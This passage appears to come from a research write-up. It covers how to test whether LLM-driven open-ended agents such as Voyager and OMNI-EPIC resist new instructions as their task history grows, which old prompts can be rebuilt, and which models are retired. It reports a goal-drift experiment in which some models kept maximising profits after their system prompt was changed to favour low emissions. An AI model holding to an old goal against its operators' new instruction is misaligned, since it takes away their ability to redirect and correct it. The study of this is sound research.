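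In an invented test, researchers ask Voyager's generator for 100 proposals under its original instruction and 100 under a new one that asks for more building. They do this with prompts from two points in a run:

| Building tasks proposed | After 10 completed tasks | After 150 completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| New instruction | 40 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

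The new instruction has a large effect early in the run. Late in the run it may have no effect, since about four in ten random shuffles would produce a gap of at least five tasks. Researchers can easily settle this by asking for more proposals. If the percentages stayed the same with 1,000 proposals under each instruction, they would be strong evidence of a small effect.

A test like this could show whether an agent becomes harder to steer as its history grows. The LMA3 and VoyagerVision experiments could not show this because the guidance never changed partway through a run.

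The two instructions should differ as little as possible. In Wang and colleagues' prompt, Voyager's ultimate goal is to discover and accomplish diverse things and to "become the best Minecraft player in the world". Researchers could delete the quoted phrase to see whether the generator proposes fewer weapons and less armour. They should also test a reworded version of the original instruction with the same meaning. If the rewording changes the proposals as much as the deletion does, the deleted phrase probably wasn't very important.

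To study drift, researchers could also reverse the test by keeping the instruction and the agent's situation the same and replacing the early task history with the late one. If the generator then proposed different tasks, that would show that the history itself affects its proposals. Some combinations would make little sense, though, such as an inventory full of iron tools alongside a history in which the agent has only collected logs.

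The closest existing experiment is the goal reversal test in *Inherited Goal Drift*. An agent maximised profits for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote the original system prompt to make low emissions the goal, kept the rest of the conversation, and let the agent continue for ten more quarters. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal, as did the "thinking" version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reasons at length before it acts. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits.

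This is good evidence that an agent's history can override a new instruction. The emails and news in the last ten quarters also contained arguments for profits, so the history may not have been the only cause. The agents also acted on their decisions, so each choice could influence later ones. Sampling repeated proposals from a single saved prompt would separate these effects and take much less compute than running the whole simulation.

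### Which prompts researchers can rebuild

To run this test on an older system, researchers need the wording of the prompt and everything the program inserted into it:

| System | What researchers have | What they would still need | Goal generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | Prompt wording, and a game that can supply new scenes | Little else, as the prompt contains no history | Codex |
| LMA3 | Prompt wording | The previous episode and the list of up to 60 goals | GPT-3.5 |
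| Voyager | Prompt wording, and the order of tasks if someone kept the event files | The exact information in each prompt | GPT-4 |
| OMNI-EPIC | Prompt wording, task descriptions and code, and each task's parents | The version of the prompt in use and the exact order of its contents | Claude 3 Opus |

ELLM is the easiest to test because researchers can create new captions in Crafter without the original logs. Du and colleagues' comparison of two prompts came close to this test, but it can't show how a long history affects steering because Codex never received one.

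OMNI-EPIC has the most useful published records among the systems whose generators read earlier tasks. Researchers could take a task's parents from Faldor and colleagues' task graphs, put them back into the published prompt, ask for the next task, and then change the instruction. They would first need to check that the original instruction reproduces some of the original tasks, because the published prompt may not be the one used in the original long run. Repeating the same prompt at a temperature of zero would add little, so they would need to raise the temperature or, better, use many different points in the run.

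Voyager's published records are much less complete, because the libraries shared through *Learned Skill Libraries* don't include the task history. Even Wang and colleagues' full checkpoints don't preserve the exact prompts. Researchers with the event files could reconstruct several plausible versions of each prompt and check whether the results agree. This would be a reasonable test of Voyager's design, but it wouldn't exactly reproduce a particular moment.

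ACES needs this kind of rerun least, since it already changes its target skills at random for every prompt.

### Which models still exist

As of December 2026, researchers can't call the original versions of Codex or GPT-4 through OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, gives these dates:

| Model | Used in | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | ELLM, in Crafter | 23 March 2023 |
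| InstructGPT models | ELLM, in Housekeep | 4 January 2024 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 version | Presumably LMA3 | 13 September 2024 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version (gpt-4-0314) | Voyager | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version (gpt-4-0613) | Voyager, as a comparison | 23 October 2026 |

One Codex model, code-davinci-002, appears on the list a second time, with a date of 4 January 2024. The second entry may reflect an exception for researchers. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reports that OpenAI responded to criticism of the shutdown by offering approved researchers access for a limited time.

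The loss of the June version of GPT-4 is especially unfortunate because it would have been the obvious substitute for the March version that Voyager used. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but most academic researchers probably can't count on this.

The drift studies will soon have the same problem. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 mini on 11 December 2026, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027, and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. Saved conversations will outlast the models, so researchers could still give GPT-4o mini's drifted portfolios to new agents. Models with public weights are safer, because anyone who keeps a copy of Qwen3-235B can rerun its part of the experiment with suitable hardware.

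Records should also include the exact version of the model. MineDojo's installation guide says only that Voyager uses GPT-4, and by 2026 OpenAI's plain name "gpt-4" referred to the June 2023 version. A user told only that a skill library came from "GPT-4" couldn't be sure which model had chosen the tasks.

### What a newer model can show

Researchers could still give Voyager's old prompts to a current model to test whether it follows a new instruction when the prompt includes a long task history. This would be useful to know about agents built today.

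A rerun with a newer model would not show what GPT-4 would have done. The newer model might ignore a request for more building that GPT-4 would have followed, or its tasks might become more varied late in the run even if GPT-4's did not. AI Snake Oil says more generally that when a replication with a newer model fails, researchers can't tell whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong.

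Like the agents that took over from GPT-4o mini, the newer model would be reading a history it didn't write, and it might continue GPT-4's pattern instead of following its own tendencies. It may also have learned about Voyager from its training data, including which tasks the original agent proposed.

Researchers can partly check whether a newer model is a good substitute for GPT-4 by giving it the original instruction and comparing its proposals with the tasks GPT-4 proposed at the same points. If the newer model usually proposes a different kind of task, its response to a new instruction would reveal very little about the original system. A close match would be encouraging but not conclusive, because two models can agree under one instruction and respond differently to another.

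Testing several unrelated models would provide better evidence. If all of them proposed far more buildings under the new instruction, the wording would probably be the cause, and it would probably have had the same effect on GPT-4. If only some did, the result would depend too much on the model to support any conclusion about the 2023 runs.
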